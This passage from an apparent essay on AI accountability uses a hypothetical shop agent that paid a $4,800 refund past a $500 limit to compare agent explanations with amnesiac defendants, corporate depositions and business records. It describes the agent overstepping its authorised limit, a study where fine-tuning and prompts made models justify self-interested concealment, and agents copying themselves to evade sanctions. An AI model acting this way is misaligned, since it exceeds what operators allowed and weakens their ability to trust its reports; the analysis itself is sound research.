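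Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that some conditions make accountability unachievable. They drew up a list of 20 from published research and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in the OpenClaw case. The count is less alarming than it sounds, because one condition is that the AI system lacks the characteristics of a natural person, which would be true of a harmless agent too. The researchers also accept that the law can assign liability to people regardless of fault. The agent itself cannot be made accountable, and in this case it posted an apology and immediately went on submitting changes to other projects.

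### Who controls the explanation

Operators can influence both what an agent does and what it says about its reasons. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating an AI system as a "proxy actor". Auditors would use its explanations as evidence of the norms it absorbed from its training and instructions, without assuming it is a moral agent.

To test this, they gave three small models extra training on everyday rules about fairness and cheating. One version of each model learned the ordinary rules, and another learned rules rewritten to favour self-interest. The models then had to choose an action and justify it in 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that an employer had chosen an unqualified candidate out of favouritism. Researchers sorted 180 explanations from each model by the kind of reason given, without knowing which version had produced each one.

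After the Llama model was trained on self-interested rules, 85 per cent of its explanations appealed to self-interest, such as protecting someone's reputation. When the researchers added a system prompt favouring honesty and fairness, all of the trained model's sampled explanations appealed to moral principles instead. An opposite prompt led the original model, with no extra training, to give self-interested reasons 85 per cent of the time. Each figure rests on only about 20 explanations, and training had less effect on a second model, Qwen. The study is also unclear about which choices were harmful, since it introduces concealment as the safe option and later treats it as misconduct. Even so, the prompts had a large effect on the explanations.

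The shop manager writes the agent's prompt. If the agent makes a payment on Monday and she tightens its instructions on Wednesday, its explanation on Friday may reflect the new instructions instead of the ones it had when it paid. She should therefore keep Monday's prompt with Monday's log. The experiment cannot show how much a new prompt would change the explanation of an old decision, because the models explained each choice as they made it.

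The versions trained on self-interested rules also stated their positions most explicitly and consistently. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a clear, consistent account of a harmful act is harder to contest than a muddled one, though they did not test this on people. They add that accountability has always depended on the explanation someone offers, not on hidden processes, so even an explanation made up afterwards reveals a model's priorities. That is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know how an agent tends to justify itself, but a manager who wants to know why one refund went through needs the reasons the agent acted on.

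### More than one party can answer in full

Kiener argues that one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. This counts against the worry about blame, which suggests that the shop loses whatever responsibility the agent takes on. He quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who says that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, neither can reduce his responsibility by pointing to the other. Kiener argues that answerability in particular is all or nothing. Someone who contributed little may have a weaker obligation to reply, and it may be right to question others first, but that person is still answerable. On this view, the manager could treat the agent as answerable without excusing anyone at the shop.

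This account of what people owe one another is convincing, but it does not fully address Lima and colleagues' concern, which is about what observers believe. People may divide blame as if more for one party meant less for another, even if they shouldn't, and a company can benefit when they do. Compensation really does work this way. If the provider repays half of the $4,800, the shop has only the other half left to recover. An operator can reduce the risk of misplaced blame by putting a person's name on every explanation its agent sends, so that the recipient knows whom to ask next.

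The manager and the agent would be answering different questions. The manager can explain why the shop let an agent make payments with only a line of text to limit them, and she can defend or change that arrangement. But she did not approve this refund, so she cannot say from her own knowledge why the agent did. If the agent's explanation is unreliable, the shop can answer fully for its own decisions and still be unable to tell the owner why the agent set the limit aside on Monday.

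## Defendants and witnesses who cannot remember

The shop's owner wants to know why the agent set the limit aside, but the agent, the only party that might be able to explain, has no memory of doing so. Courts have often faced this problem with people. They have tried defendants who could not remember the crime, and they have rules for witnesses who have forgotten what they saw but once wrote it down.

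The law separates three questions about a defendant who cannot remember the act. Guilt depends on what the defendant did and their state of mind at the time. Ability to stand trial, which English lawyers call fitness to plead, depends on whether the defendant can now follow the case and take part in the defence. Fitness for punishment depends on the defendant's state of mind when the state carries out the sentence. Amnesia that begins after a crime cannot change whether the defendant committed it, so the leading cases are about trial and punishment.

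### Podola and the fear of feigned amnesia

In July 1959, a gunman killed a police officer in the entrance to a block of flats in West London. Police arrested Guenther Podola three days later, and he said he could not remember anything up to the day after his arrest. The prosecution said he was faking and had "the strongest motive in the world" for it, as The Press reported in *Podola Defence Rests Case* (1959).

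Before Podola, no English defendant on record had argued that memory loss should prevent a trial, according to Brown's *Hysterical Amnesia and Plea in Bar of Trial* (1960). The court spent nine days on the point. Podola's lawyer compared his client's mind to a railway engine that had shed a carriage but kept running. The jury decided that the amnesia was not genuine, and the judge held that even genuine amnesia would not have made Podola unfit to plead. The trial ended in a death sentence.

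The Court of Criminal Appeal agreed with the judge. It held that a defendant who claims to be unfit for trial must prove it on the balance of probabilities, and that even a real loss of memory was not enough to make him unfit. Under a test from 1836, the accused had to be able to "comprehend" the proceedings so as to make a proper defence. Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, took "comprehend" to mean no more than "understand". A man who could enter a plea, knew that he could object to jurors and followed the case was fit for trial.

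The court also worried about abuse. The prosecution had warned that every drunkard and every concussed motorist would claim to be unfit. Locke gave a similar reason for letting courts punish drunkards who remember nothing. Brown thought the danger was small, because a successful plea could mean detention for life. He also objected that the argument assumes the defendant is guilty. A concussed motorist may have driven recklessly because a passenger threatened him and then fled the crash, and if the motorist has forgotten this, nobody will raise it in his defence. Brown compared an amnesiac at his own trial to a spectator, who knows only what he sees and hears in the courtroom.

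The comparison fits Friday's agent well, since it knows only what the manager has put in its prompt. By Lord Parker's standard, a trial can go ahead if the defendant understands it as well as a spectator would. The ruling on genuine amnesia made no difference to Podola, who was hanged, because the jury had not believed that he had lost his memory. The Spectator's *Unfitness* (1960) remarked that if he was faking, he had picked a condition that doctors had hardly ever seen.

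A later English defendant had a condition more like an agent's. His lawyers said he had anterograde amnesia, a severe difficulty in keeping new memories, and could not follow his trial. He thought he was fit to plead, and a jury agreed. The appeal court refused to overturn the jury's finding, as LCCSA reports in *R v M (2003)*. An agent would have less trouble following a short hearing than this man was said to have, because the whole hearing could stay in its context window.

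### Wilson and reconstruction from outside evidence

American courts have dealt with amnesia that nobody disputed. *Wilson v. United States* (1968) arose from two robberies in Washington in October 1964. Two men took a driver's car at gunpoint, and about twenty minutes later two men held up a pharmacy. The police chased the stolen car until it hit a tree. They found one man dead inside and the other, Robert Wilson, unconscious with a fractured skull. He woke three weeks later with no memory of anything since the afternoon of the robberies, and he never recovered it. His mind was otherwise normal. A judge sitting without a jury convicted him, and he appealed, arguing that it was unfair to try a man who could not tell his own lawyer what had happened.

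Judge Wright, who wrote the main opinion for the appeals court, rejected any general rule. Amnesia does not always prevent a fair trial, he held, but it sometimes can. He sent the case back to the trial judge for detailed findings on six matters:

1. How far the amnesia affected Wilson's ability to consult and help his lawyer.
2. How far it affected his ability to testify.
3. How far others could reconstruct the evidence without his memory, including evidence for any reasonably possible alibi.
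4. How far the government helped the defence to do this.
5. How strong the prosecution's case was, and above all whether it ruled out every reasonable hypothesis of innocence.
6. Anything else that bore on whether the trial was fair.

The item on reconstruction matters most here because it allows outside evidence to replace the defendant's memory. The judge who first ruled Wilson fit for trial had relied on the same idea. He said nobody had shown that other sources could not provide substantially the same information as Wilson's own recollection. To protect the defendant, Wright added that if there was a substantial possibility that Wilson could have established a defence but for his amnesia, the court should presume that he would have done so.

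The three appeal judges disagreed about how much the amnesia mattered. Judge Leventhal would have upheld the conviction, and voted to send the case back only to avoid a three-way split. He thought a man who has forgotten a crime "can rightly be held to account" if the evidence of what he did is clear. Judge Fahy would have thrown the conviction out. He thought Wilson was mentally absent from the events, so trying him was much like trying a man who was not in the room.

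Later American courts have stayed close to Wright's approach. In *United States v. Swanson* (1978), another federal appeals court said that no court to consider the matter had found amnesia alone enough to make a defendant unfit for trial. According to *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial*, a third adopted a similar list of factors but declined to follow Wright's two-step procedure, in which the judge predicts before the trial whether it will be fair and checks afterwards whether it was. Amnesia can also affect how a court should weigh the evidence. In a case from Papua New Guinea, the appeal judges faulted a conviction partly because the trial judge had overlooked the accused's inability to give his own account, according to the headnote published by PacLII, a database of Pacific law.

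Wright's list works quite well as a checklist for the manager. On Friday, the agent can discuss the refund sensibly with her, and the log lets both of them reconstruct the payment. If she keeps an audit log, the agent depends on her to disclose it, as Wilson depended on the government. The item about lost defences is the hardest to satisfy. If the customer's message had falsely claimed a manager's approval, the log would not show it, and the agent would have lost its best excuse without knowing it had one. By Wright's reasoning, the manager should not treat the agent's admission of fault as final while an explanation like this remains a real possibility. She should also save customers' messages in future.

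### Madison and understanding without remembering

Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Alabama in 1985, and a jury convicted him of capital murder. Decades later, on death row, he had several strokes, developed dementia, and said he could no longer recall the killing. The US Supreme Court had already held that the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments prevents a state from executing a prisoner who cannot rationally understand the reason for the execution. In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the Court considered whether forgetting the crime is enough to bar execution under that rule.

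The Court held, by five votes to three, that it is not. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the standard is about "understanding, not memory". Nobody alive remembers the American Civil War, but people can understand it. Someone whose mother tells her she was sent home on her first day of school for hitting a classmate will have no trouble grasping the story. Similarly, a person who blacked out during a crime and later learned what he had done could see why the state wanted to punish him.

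The Court added that memory loss can still count when it combines with other problems. A prisoner may be unable to form new memories, so that what he learns about his crime "will be quickly forgotten", or may be unable to take in the information at all. Dementia can have either effect, so the justices told the Alabama court to reconsider Madison's understanding and expressed no view on the answer. Madison's lawyers had by then accepted that forgetting alone was not enough, so the two sides disagreed less about memory than it might appear from the ruling. The dissenting justices mainly complained that his lawyers had replaced the question the Court had agreed to hear with a different one.

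An agent with the log in its prompt can do what Kagan describes. It can state what happened, identify the instruction the payment violated and explain why the shop might withdraw its access to the payment system. The qualification about new knowledge also applies, since a reprimand given on Friday will not be available to the agent in Saturday's session unless somebody saves it.

An agent reading its log most resembles a defendant whose ability to stand trial is in doubt. The manager has to find out whether an agent that knows the events only from a file can usefully take part in an inquiry into them, and courts have found that people in that position often can. Fitness for punishment is not really at issue in the shop. The Court required understanding because retribution has no value when the prisoner cannot grasp its meaning, but the manager is not seeking retribution. A $500 cap in the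 payment system would work whether or not the agent understood why it was there. Guilt is not the closest parallel either, since it depends on what happened on Monday, and the log is evidence of that whoever reads it.

Someone who can take part in a legal proceeding may still be the wrong defendant, since people can understand the Civil War without having fought in it. The Court could safely base its standard on understanding alone because nobody disputed that Madison was the man who had fired the gun.

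### Refreshing a memory and replacing it

Courts are stricter about records when a witness relies on them. Niehoff (2021), in *Recollections Refreshed and Recorded*, explains the American rules using a 2005 hit-and-run in Michigan, when a squad of cheerleaders turned a fleeing truck's licence number into a chant to remember it. Niehoff imagines that their coach also wrote the number on a restaurant receipt, and that a prosecutor shows her the receipt long afterwards while preparing her for trial.

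In one version of the story, the receipt brings the number back to her. She also remembers that the letters sounded like "hit and run", which is not written on the receipt. She can then testify from memory, and the evidence the jury hears is her testimony rather than the receipt. Lawyers call this refreshing a witness's memory, and Rule 612 of the US Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* covers it. The rule generally entitles the other side to inspect the document, question the witness about it and introduce the relevant parts as evidence.

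In another version, the coach recognises her own handwriting, but the number means nothing to her. The prosecutor now needs the receipt itself as evidence. This would normally count as hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. *Rule 803* contains an exception, numbered 803(5), for what it calls a recorded recollection. A record qualifies on three conditions:

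- The witness once knew about the matter but cannot now recall it well enough to testify fully and accurately.
- The witness made the record, or adopted it, when the matter was fresh in the witness's memory.
- The record accurately reflects what the witness knew.

Unlike the coach, an agent reading its notes on Friday has no memory to refresh in the sense of Rule 612, because Monday's session left no trace in the model's weights. Any details in its reply that are missing from the notes must come from its training, guesswork or some other record. Searchable memory makes the comparison a little closer, because a payment number in one file might lead the agent to a note it had not opened, much as one memory leads to another. But the manager could do the same search herself. The safeguard in Rule 612 is still worth borrowing, so before relying on the agent's account, she should look at everything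 it read.

Rule 803(5) is a better match, at least for the line about broken goods. Monday's session had the order and the customer's message in its context window when it wrote that line, so the matter was fresher than it usually is when a person makes a note. A digest that Wednesday's session wrote from Monday's notes would fail the freshness requirement, because the original material was gone by then. The harness wrote the action log, so the agent would have had to adopt it on Monday for the rule to apply. One could perhaps argue that it did so by reading the payment confirmation and continuing its work, but agreeing with the log on Friday would be too late. A lawyer would more naturally offer the log as a business record.

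The note's accuracy is harder to establish. The coach can vouch for her receipt because she remembers seeing the truck, calling out the number and writing it down, even though she has forgotten the number. Niehoff contrasts her with Reginald Taylor, a witness in a Texas murder case, *Johnson v. State* (1998). Taylor had given the police a written statement, but at trial he acknowledged his signature and claimed to remember almost nothing else. The appeal court held that the trial judge should not have admitted the statement, and it reversed the conviction.

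Friday's agent has no more information about how its note was made than Taylor claimed to have about his statement. The problem is worse with the agent because it is probably far more willing to vouch for the note. If the manager asks whether the note is accurate, the agent may well say yes, even though it has no information on whether Monday's session checked a photograph of the goods or simply copied the customer's complaint. The rule also assumes that the author of the record and the witness in court are the same person, and whether that holds for the agent is still disputed.

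The federal rules do not seem to allow for an agent as a witness. They begin from the principle that "Every person is competent to be a witness", and they require an oath designed to impress the duty of truthfulness on the witness's conscience. American rule-makers have instead considered AI output as machine-generated evidence. A draft Rule 707, which *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces, would have required such evidence to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony when no expert was called to present it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in May but did not recommend action on it for the time being. Under this approach, a court would examine the process that produced the agent's explanation rather than take the agent's word for it.

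### Whether forgetting changes what someone deserves

A court can decide that an amnesiac is fit for trial without deciding whether he deserves less punishment. Philosophers have argued about whether he does. In *Memory and Punishment*, Birch (2000) argues that committing a crime does not make someone responsible for it forever. On this view, people are responsible for a past wrong only if they remember doing it and also remember themselves and their lives at the time. If an offender has lost those memories, Birch would not punish him, even if his character and moral beliefs have not changed and he remembers most of the rest of his life.

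On this account, Friday's agent is not responsible for the refund, and giving it the log would not change that, because reading about the refund is not the same as remembering it.

McDougal (2024), in *Amnesia and Punishment*, rejects the idea that desert depends on memory. One objection to that idea is that offenders could then control how much punishment they deserved by controlling what they remembered. Bernecker, in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, describes an experiment in which participants who were told to forget recalled about 24 per cent fewer personal events from the previous week than those told to remember. This suggests that people have some control over forgetting, though it doesn't show that they could forget a murder.

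Bernecker, citing Birch, distinguishes a man who loses his memory through no fault of his own from one who takes a forgetting pill before committing a crime. Only the innocent loss can reduce responsibility. This distinction prevents people from escaping responsibility by deliberately erasing their memories, but it also weakens the claim that memory is what matters, because neither man remembers his crime and the one who took the pill is still responsible.

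In *Punishment and amnesia*, Pruss (2025) describes a hero who suffers amnesia as a result of the very act that deserves a reward. It would clearly still be right to reward her, so Pruss argues that forgetting does not automatically cancel what people deserve, whether they did good or wrong. Someone might answer that a reward can express gratitude whatever its recipient remembers, whereas punishment is supposed to mean something to the offender. Still, given the example, Birch would have to explain why memory matters only for blame.

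How much else a person has forgotten may also matter. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Punishment and Memory*, the philosopher Roger Crisp imagines three people who once committed a serious violent crime. Forgetful has lost all memory of the crime but is otherwise well. Demented can remember only the last 20 seconds and has no psychological connection to her earlier self. Tenacious is like Demented except that she vividly remembers the crime and becomes distressed when someone reminds her of it. Crisp expects most people to accept punishing Forgetful and many to think it unjust to punish Demented. He guesses that fewer would object to punishing Tenacious, though he has not surveyed anyone.

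A fresh session of the shop's agent has kept the skills and tendencies it had on Monday, as Forgetful has, but it remembers no more of its past than Demented does. With the log in its prompt, it may sound like Tenacious and even apologise. The resemblance is superficial, because Tenacious remembers the crime, whereas the agent has only read about the refund. One of Crisp's readers pointed out that people can sincerely believe they committed crimes they had nothing to do with, and Crisp replied that he meant only true memories.

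McDougal treats the unease that many people feel about punishing amnesiacs as a reason for mercy, because amnesiacs who cannot access their past motives cannot fully understand how they brought the punishment on themselves or fit their decision into the story of their lives. This explains the gap in the shop's log better than the legal cases do. Wilson's lawyer could reconstruct where he was and what he was carrying, but no witness could say what he had been thinking. The manager likewise has a record of the payment but not the motive. McDougal holds that losing access to the motive does not change what the offender deserves, but it is a bigger problem for the manager because she was asking about the motive.

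Some of the blame for that gap may belong to the shop. Bernecker discusses the view that people can be at fault for forgetting when they knew that their memory was poor and took no precautions, such as writing a reminder. The shop knew in advance that the agent would lose Monday's context. Precautions should also match the stakes. An operator has good reason to save more of each session for an agent that can pay out thousands of dollars than for one that recommends films.

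### Defendants whom the courts already knew to be responsible

The defendants in the human cases were all plainly the kind of being that can be responsible for a crime, which nobody has established about an AI agent. Podola's lawyers never claimed that he was legally insane when the officer died, Wilson had no mental illness then or later, and a jury had convicted Madison long before his strokes. Any memory loss came after the crime, so the judges had to decide only what that loss took away.

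The cases support the conclusion that if the agent was responsible for the refund on Monday, losing Monday's context does not by itself end its responsibility. But they give no reason to think it was responsible in the first place, and neither would a better log. If it was not responsible, even McDougal's mercy would not apply, since only someone who deserves punishment can receive mercy.

The courts could also identify the defendant by his living body. Rescuers took Wilson from the wreck to hospital, and the same man later sat in court, whatever he remembered. Pruss's hero is easy to identify and reward for the same reason. But if Monday's agent had stopped a fraud instead of overpaying, and the manager had twenty sessions open on Friday, she would have no obvious way to decide which of them deserved her thanks.

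The two cases also differ in who needs protection. Wright's six factors protect a defendant who may go to prison for something he did not do. In the shop, a faulty reconstruction is more likely to hurt a human than the agent. If the agent reads its notes and wrongly concludes that a supervisor approved the refund, the supervisor may lose her job. She should therefore be able to see the log, question the explanation and look for another.

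## How companies answer from their files

The courts could identify Wilson and Madison by their bodies, whatever the two men had forgotten. A company has no body or memory of its own, but customers, regulators and courts regularly ask companies to explain what they did. Companies are therefore the closest existing case of something that answers for its past without remembering it. Staff leave, so the people who answer for a decision are often not the ones who made it. A bank may have to use its files to explain a loan from fifteen years ago because everyone who worked on it has retired.

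### How a group can have reasons of its own

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that companies can be morally responsible in their own right because each has a "corporate internal decision structure": a chart of offices and levels that shows who decides what, and rules for telling when a decision counts as the company's. If a shop's policy lets managers approve large refunds, a manager acts for the shop when she approves one under that policy, but not when she takes money from the till for a friend. Critics objected that decisions in real companies often don't follow the official structure.

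Christian List and Philip Pettit start from the more general question of what makes anything an agent. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit imagines a six-inch robot that sets fallen bottles upright. The robot is an agent because it registers where the bottles are, has the goal of keeping them upright, and reliably acts on that goal in normal conditions. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, says that even a thermostat can qualify as an agent in this sense. So can a company, and economists routinely explain what firms do by attributing beliefs and goals to them.

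Being responsible takes more than this. List gives three conditions:

- **Moral agency.** The entity can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and those judgments can guide what it does.
- **Relevant information.** It has the information it needs to make such judgments, or reasonable access to it.
- **Free choice.** It has the freedom and control that its choices require.

Most animals lack moral agency. A cat pursues goals, but it cannot judge a goal to be wrong and give it up for that reason. List argues that a company with suitable procedures can respond to reasons in this way, and he sees no conceptual obstacle to a future robot doing so.

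A company's judgments can also differ from those of its members. Suppose three managers must decide whether to pay a refund, which is due only if the goods arrived broken and the customer complained in time. Ann thinks the goods were broken but the complaint was late. Ben thinks both conditions hold. Cara thinks the complaint was in time but the goods were intact. Two of the three then believe the goods were broken, two believe the complaint was in time, and two believe no refund is due. Pettit concludes that a group cannot form its views by majority vote alone. It has to check each new view against those it has already endorsed, and revise one of them when they conflict.

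Files help a company make consistent new decisions as well as explain old ones. Morrison and Mota describe a "corporate mind" as a set of long-lived beliefs and intentions that drives an organisation's activity. Those beliefs can outlast the staff who formed them only if somebody records them or passes them on. An agent with searchable memory could do something similar by comparing each refund with earlier ones before it pays, which it could not do if its operator kept only an audit log.

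### Speaking for a company

Pettit thinks companies resemble people, and differ from his robot, because they can speak for themselves through authorised spokespersons. He distinguishes reporting an attitude from avowing it. If someone reports that she probably intends to go to a party and then stays at home, she can say that she misread her own mind. If she instead avows the intention by saying "I'll be there", she can later say that she changed her mind, but she can't plausibly claim to have been wrong about what she intended.

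Spokespersons avow on a company's behalf, which means their words commit the company. If a company's officers sign a loan agreement, the shareholders can't later argue that the officers misreported what the company meant to do, because its members have accepted, explicitly or not, that they must live up to what the officers say in its name.

American civil procedure has made a routine of questioning companies. Before a trial, lawyers can question a witness under oath in a deposition. An article in Colorado Lawyer (2024) quotes courts as saying that nobody can literally take the deposition of a corporation, which instead "appears vicariously through its designee". The procedure comes from Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whose current wording ALFA International's *Preparing a Client for a 30(B)(6) Deposition in the Future* reproduces. It works as follows:

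1. One side names the company as the witness and lists the matters it wants to ask about.
2. The two sides discuss those matters in good faith.
3. The company chooses one or more officers, directors, managing agents or other willing people to testify for it.
4. It prepares them, using its files and what their colleagues know.
5. They testify about information "known or reasonably available to the organization".

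Bloomberg Law's *Are You the Person Most Knowledgeable About PMK Discovery?* explains that the rule does not require the witness to have personal knowledge of the events, although the company must make a conscientious effort to choose knowledgeable people. Bunce's *Who Speaks for the Company* notes that the witness must find out what the rest of the company knows, unlike a particular officer questioned under Rule 30(b)(1). If she says she does not know something, a court may attribute her ignorance to the company. Carlton Fields' *Taking and Defending Rule 30(b)(6) Depositions for Young Lawyers* warns that her testimony can bind the company in ways it did not intend.

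The American Association for Justice explains that rule-makers added the words "or other entity" to the rule in 2007 so that no organisation could avoid questioning because of its legal form. But the rule still depends on the organisation being able to choose and prepare someone to speak for it.

### Why a court trusts the files

A company's written records are normally hearsay, but Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for records of a regularly conducted activity. Unlike the exception for a forgetful witness's own notes, this one does not require the author to testify. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and must make such records as a regular practice. A custodian or another qualified witness can testify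 that these conditions are met, or certify it in writing. The other side can still object that the source of the information, or the way the record was prepared, makes it untrustworthy.

The rule is based on routine record-keeping rather than recollection, so it suits an action log. The harness logs every payment as it happens, and an engineer can explain how. Some American courts would not even treat such an entry as hearsay, because no person asserted anything in it.

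The agent's note about broken goods is weaker evidence. The agent may write notes routinely, but if this one repeats the customer's complaint, the information came from someone who had no duty to the shop to report accurately, and courts generally do not extend the exception to such statements. The agent's Friday explanation would be weaker still, because the agent composes it days later and in response to a dispute.

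### What a company knows when no employee knows it all

A company's knowledge may be spread among its staff. American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than that in a single sum by handing a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000. The bank did not report these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena in 1985. A jury convicted the bank but acquitted the customer and two former head tellers.

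In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank appealed its conviction, partly because the trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". Under that instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it for having a poor communications network. Judge Bownes upheld the instruction and the conviction. He reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee had all of it.

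The bank's objection still has some force, because an organisation in which nobody connects two facts may be careless without being dishonest. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar jury instruction in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC. The court worried that jurors could find guilty knowledge by combining facts that different employees held innocently. The bank's case required little combining, however, because the head tellers knew about both the withdrawals and the duty to report. A memo in May 1983 had told every branch manager and head teller to report multiple transactions totalling more than $10,000 in a day.

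The judge did not let the jury add up employees' intentions in the same way. To find that the bank had acted wilfully, jurors needed either an employee who wilfully failed to file a report or "flagrant organizational indifference" to the law. According to testimony, a head teller once deliberately failed to file a report because the man was "a good customer".

Suppose one session of the shop's agent reads the $500 limit, another learns that the same customer has claimed for broken goods four times this year, and a third approves his refund. If a court treated sessions like employees, it could say that the shop knew all of this, which would give the shop a reason to connect its sessions' records before it pays anyone. The combined records could show that the shop knew of a risk, but not why the third session approved the refund, because that depends on what happened in that session.

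### Friday's session as a company witness

Each part of this machinery has a rough counterpart in the shop.

| In a company | In the shop | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The action log and the agent's notes | Staff can often explain what a file leaves out |
| Prepared witness | A fresh session with the records in its prompt | The session cannot question the one that acted |
| Decision structure | The model and its instructions | The instructions influence the model but do not define its authority |
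| Collective knowledge | The records of all the agent's sessions | A session knows nothing of the others until software connects them |

A company's decision structure is the hardest part to apply to an AI agent. French's rules separate what a company does from what its staff do without authority. Under those rules, the $4,800 refund was not the shop's decision because only a manager could approve it, though a court might still hold the shop to it. If the agent's decision structure is its instructions, the refund wasn't the agent's decision either. If the structure also includes whatever the model does with those instructions, every output counts as the agent's decision, and the rules can't distinguish authorized outputs from unauthorized ones.

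Suppose the shop's insurer refuses to cover the loss, the dispute goes to court, and the insurer asks to question the shop about the refund. Rule 30(b)(6) was written for human witnesses, but suppose the shop could send Friday's session instead. Its lawyers would load the log, the notes, the policy file and the prompt from Monday. They would also have to tell the session what the agent's records don't contain, such as who decided to leave the payment system without a cap. The session could then give a good account of the sequence of events, perhaps a better one than a human witness who had a week to read the same papers.

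Answering would become difficult when the insurer asked why the agent ignored the limit. If a human clerk had approved the refund, the company's witness would have gone to ask her. If the clerk had died, an honest witness would say that the file gives broken goods as the reason and that the shop knows nothing more. Friday's session is in the same position because nobody can consult Monday's session. It should therefore say what the notes contain and where they came from. If it says "I approved the refund because the goods were broken", the insurer may mistake this for testimony from whoever made the decision.

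In this example the session speaks for the shop, as company witnesses do, because the shop chose it, decided what it would read and would bear the consequences of its answers. The session could speak for the agent, as an officer speaks for a company, only if its words settled what the agent is committed to, and they don't. If Friday's session says that it gave the limit too little weight, and a fuller record later proves otherwise, it can say that the evidence misled it. Pettit argues that someone who avows an attitude gives up that excuse, so the session is reporting on the agent, even though it says "I".

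The agent's promises have the same weakness. If one session promises to refer such cases to the manager, other sessions aren't bound by that and might have promised something different. An engineer could fix some of this by saving the promise to a shared store, loading it into every later session and blocking any payment that breaks it. The agent would then keep its word quite reliably. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) describes a properly organised group as "capable of making and honoring commitments", and this arrangement would at least imitate that. But the manager could delete the promise the next morning, and nobody could hold the agent to it against the operator's wishes. A company's lender, by contrast, can enforce a loan agreement even if every shareholder regrets it.

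### Giving an AI agent an address

Companies can keep commitments partly because the law gives them property of their own. Pettit stresses asset lock-in, which means that shareholders can sell their shares but cannot withdraw their capital at will, so the money is more likely to be there when someone sues. A court can fine the company or restrict its licence to operate, and List adds that the people who ran it, authorised its decisions or designed its procedures may also be responsible. A registered company also remains the same legal entity when its staff and offices change. The shop's agent has no property, and it is a distinct thing mainly because the shop's software gives it a name and a set of files.

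In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose that societies could supply some of what is missing. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society attaches to something because it is useful to do so, whether or not that thing is conscious. The bundle must also be "addressable", meaning that others can identify its holder, communicate with that holder and impose consequences on it. Their model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when its owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

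Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They suggest that such an agent might have to register and hold capital or insurance. If it caused harm, a court could seize the money or withdraw the registration it needs to do business. The agent could try to evade these penalties by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as a failed firm reopens under another name. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose that registrars trace each agent's origins and restrict new agents from any operator that has already incurred sanctions. A court would treat the whole working system as the "person", including the model, the running instance, its capital and its registration.

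A simpler rule would require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues reply that sponsors can die, disappear or deny that they could have foreseen what their agent did. This is a fair point about abandoned agents, but it is no reason to register the shop's agent, whose operator is easy to find. The law can also make sponsors pay regardless of what they foresaw, so a sponsor's denial doesn't have to succeed.

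Registration could even make things worse where an operator exists. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. Leibo and colleagues take one of their ideas from the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could trade with and that capped what the owner might have to pay. If an agent with a fund of $1,000 wrongly charged a customer $4,800, a similar cap would leave the customer $3,800 short. Compulsory insurance would reduce this risk, but so would making the operator pay. The threat of losing money can also deter only an agent that acts to protect its money, and an operator may have good reasons not to want such an agent.

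List's view of AI is closer to the older debate about companies. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, he suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them capable of moral agency, someone has agreed to take on liability for them, or both. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring moral agency is too demanding when there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that agreements to transfer liability work only because of norms about group responsibility that people can justify without mentioning AI. The shop could therefore accept liability for the agent's payments today, before anyone decides whether the agent is a person or a moral agent.

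The comparison with companies can also count against holding AI systems responsible. List notes that Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä draw the same parallel but deny that either robots or collective agents are morally responsible. List himself warns against concluding that a group is responsible just because it would be unfortunate if nobody were. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but no one was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks such a company can be responsible, but only if it meets his conditions.

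Leibo and colleagues avoid that mistake by denying that there is any fact about personhood to discover. They ask only which obligations it would be useful to assign. But a legal status can be useful without showing whether an agent can give its reasons. A court can sell an arrested ship to pay for a collision, but it has to ask the crew why the ship was off course. If the shop's agent had a registration number and a bank account, the owner might recover the $4,800 from it, but the manager would still have only the log and the notes to explain Monday's decision.

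## Experiments on whether models can report why they acted

If a clerk ignores a spending limit, the company can at least ask her why. The shop's manager could likewise have questioned the agent on Monday, before its session ended. But if models cannot report their reasons even during the session, the manager gains little by saving it to question the agent on Friday. Experiments on people and on models give some idea of how useful such reports would be.

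### How people explain choices they did not make

A human clerk's account would not be perfect either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. According to the summary in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. They cited differences that did not exist. This is confabulation, a sincere-seeming explanation that someone makes up after the fact without drawing on what caused the act.

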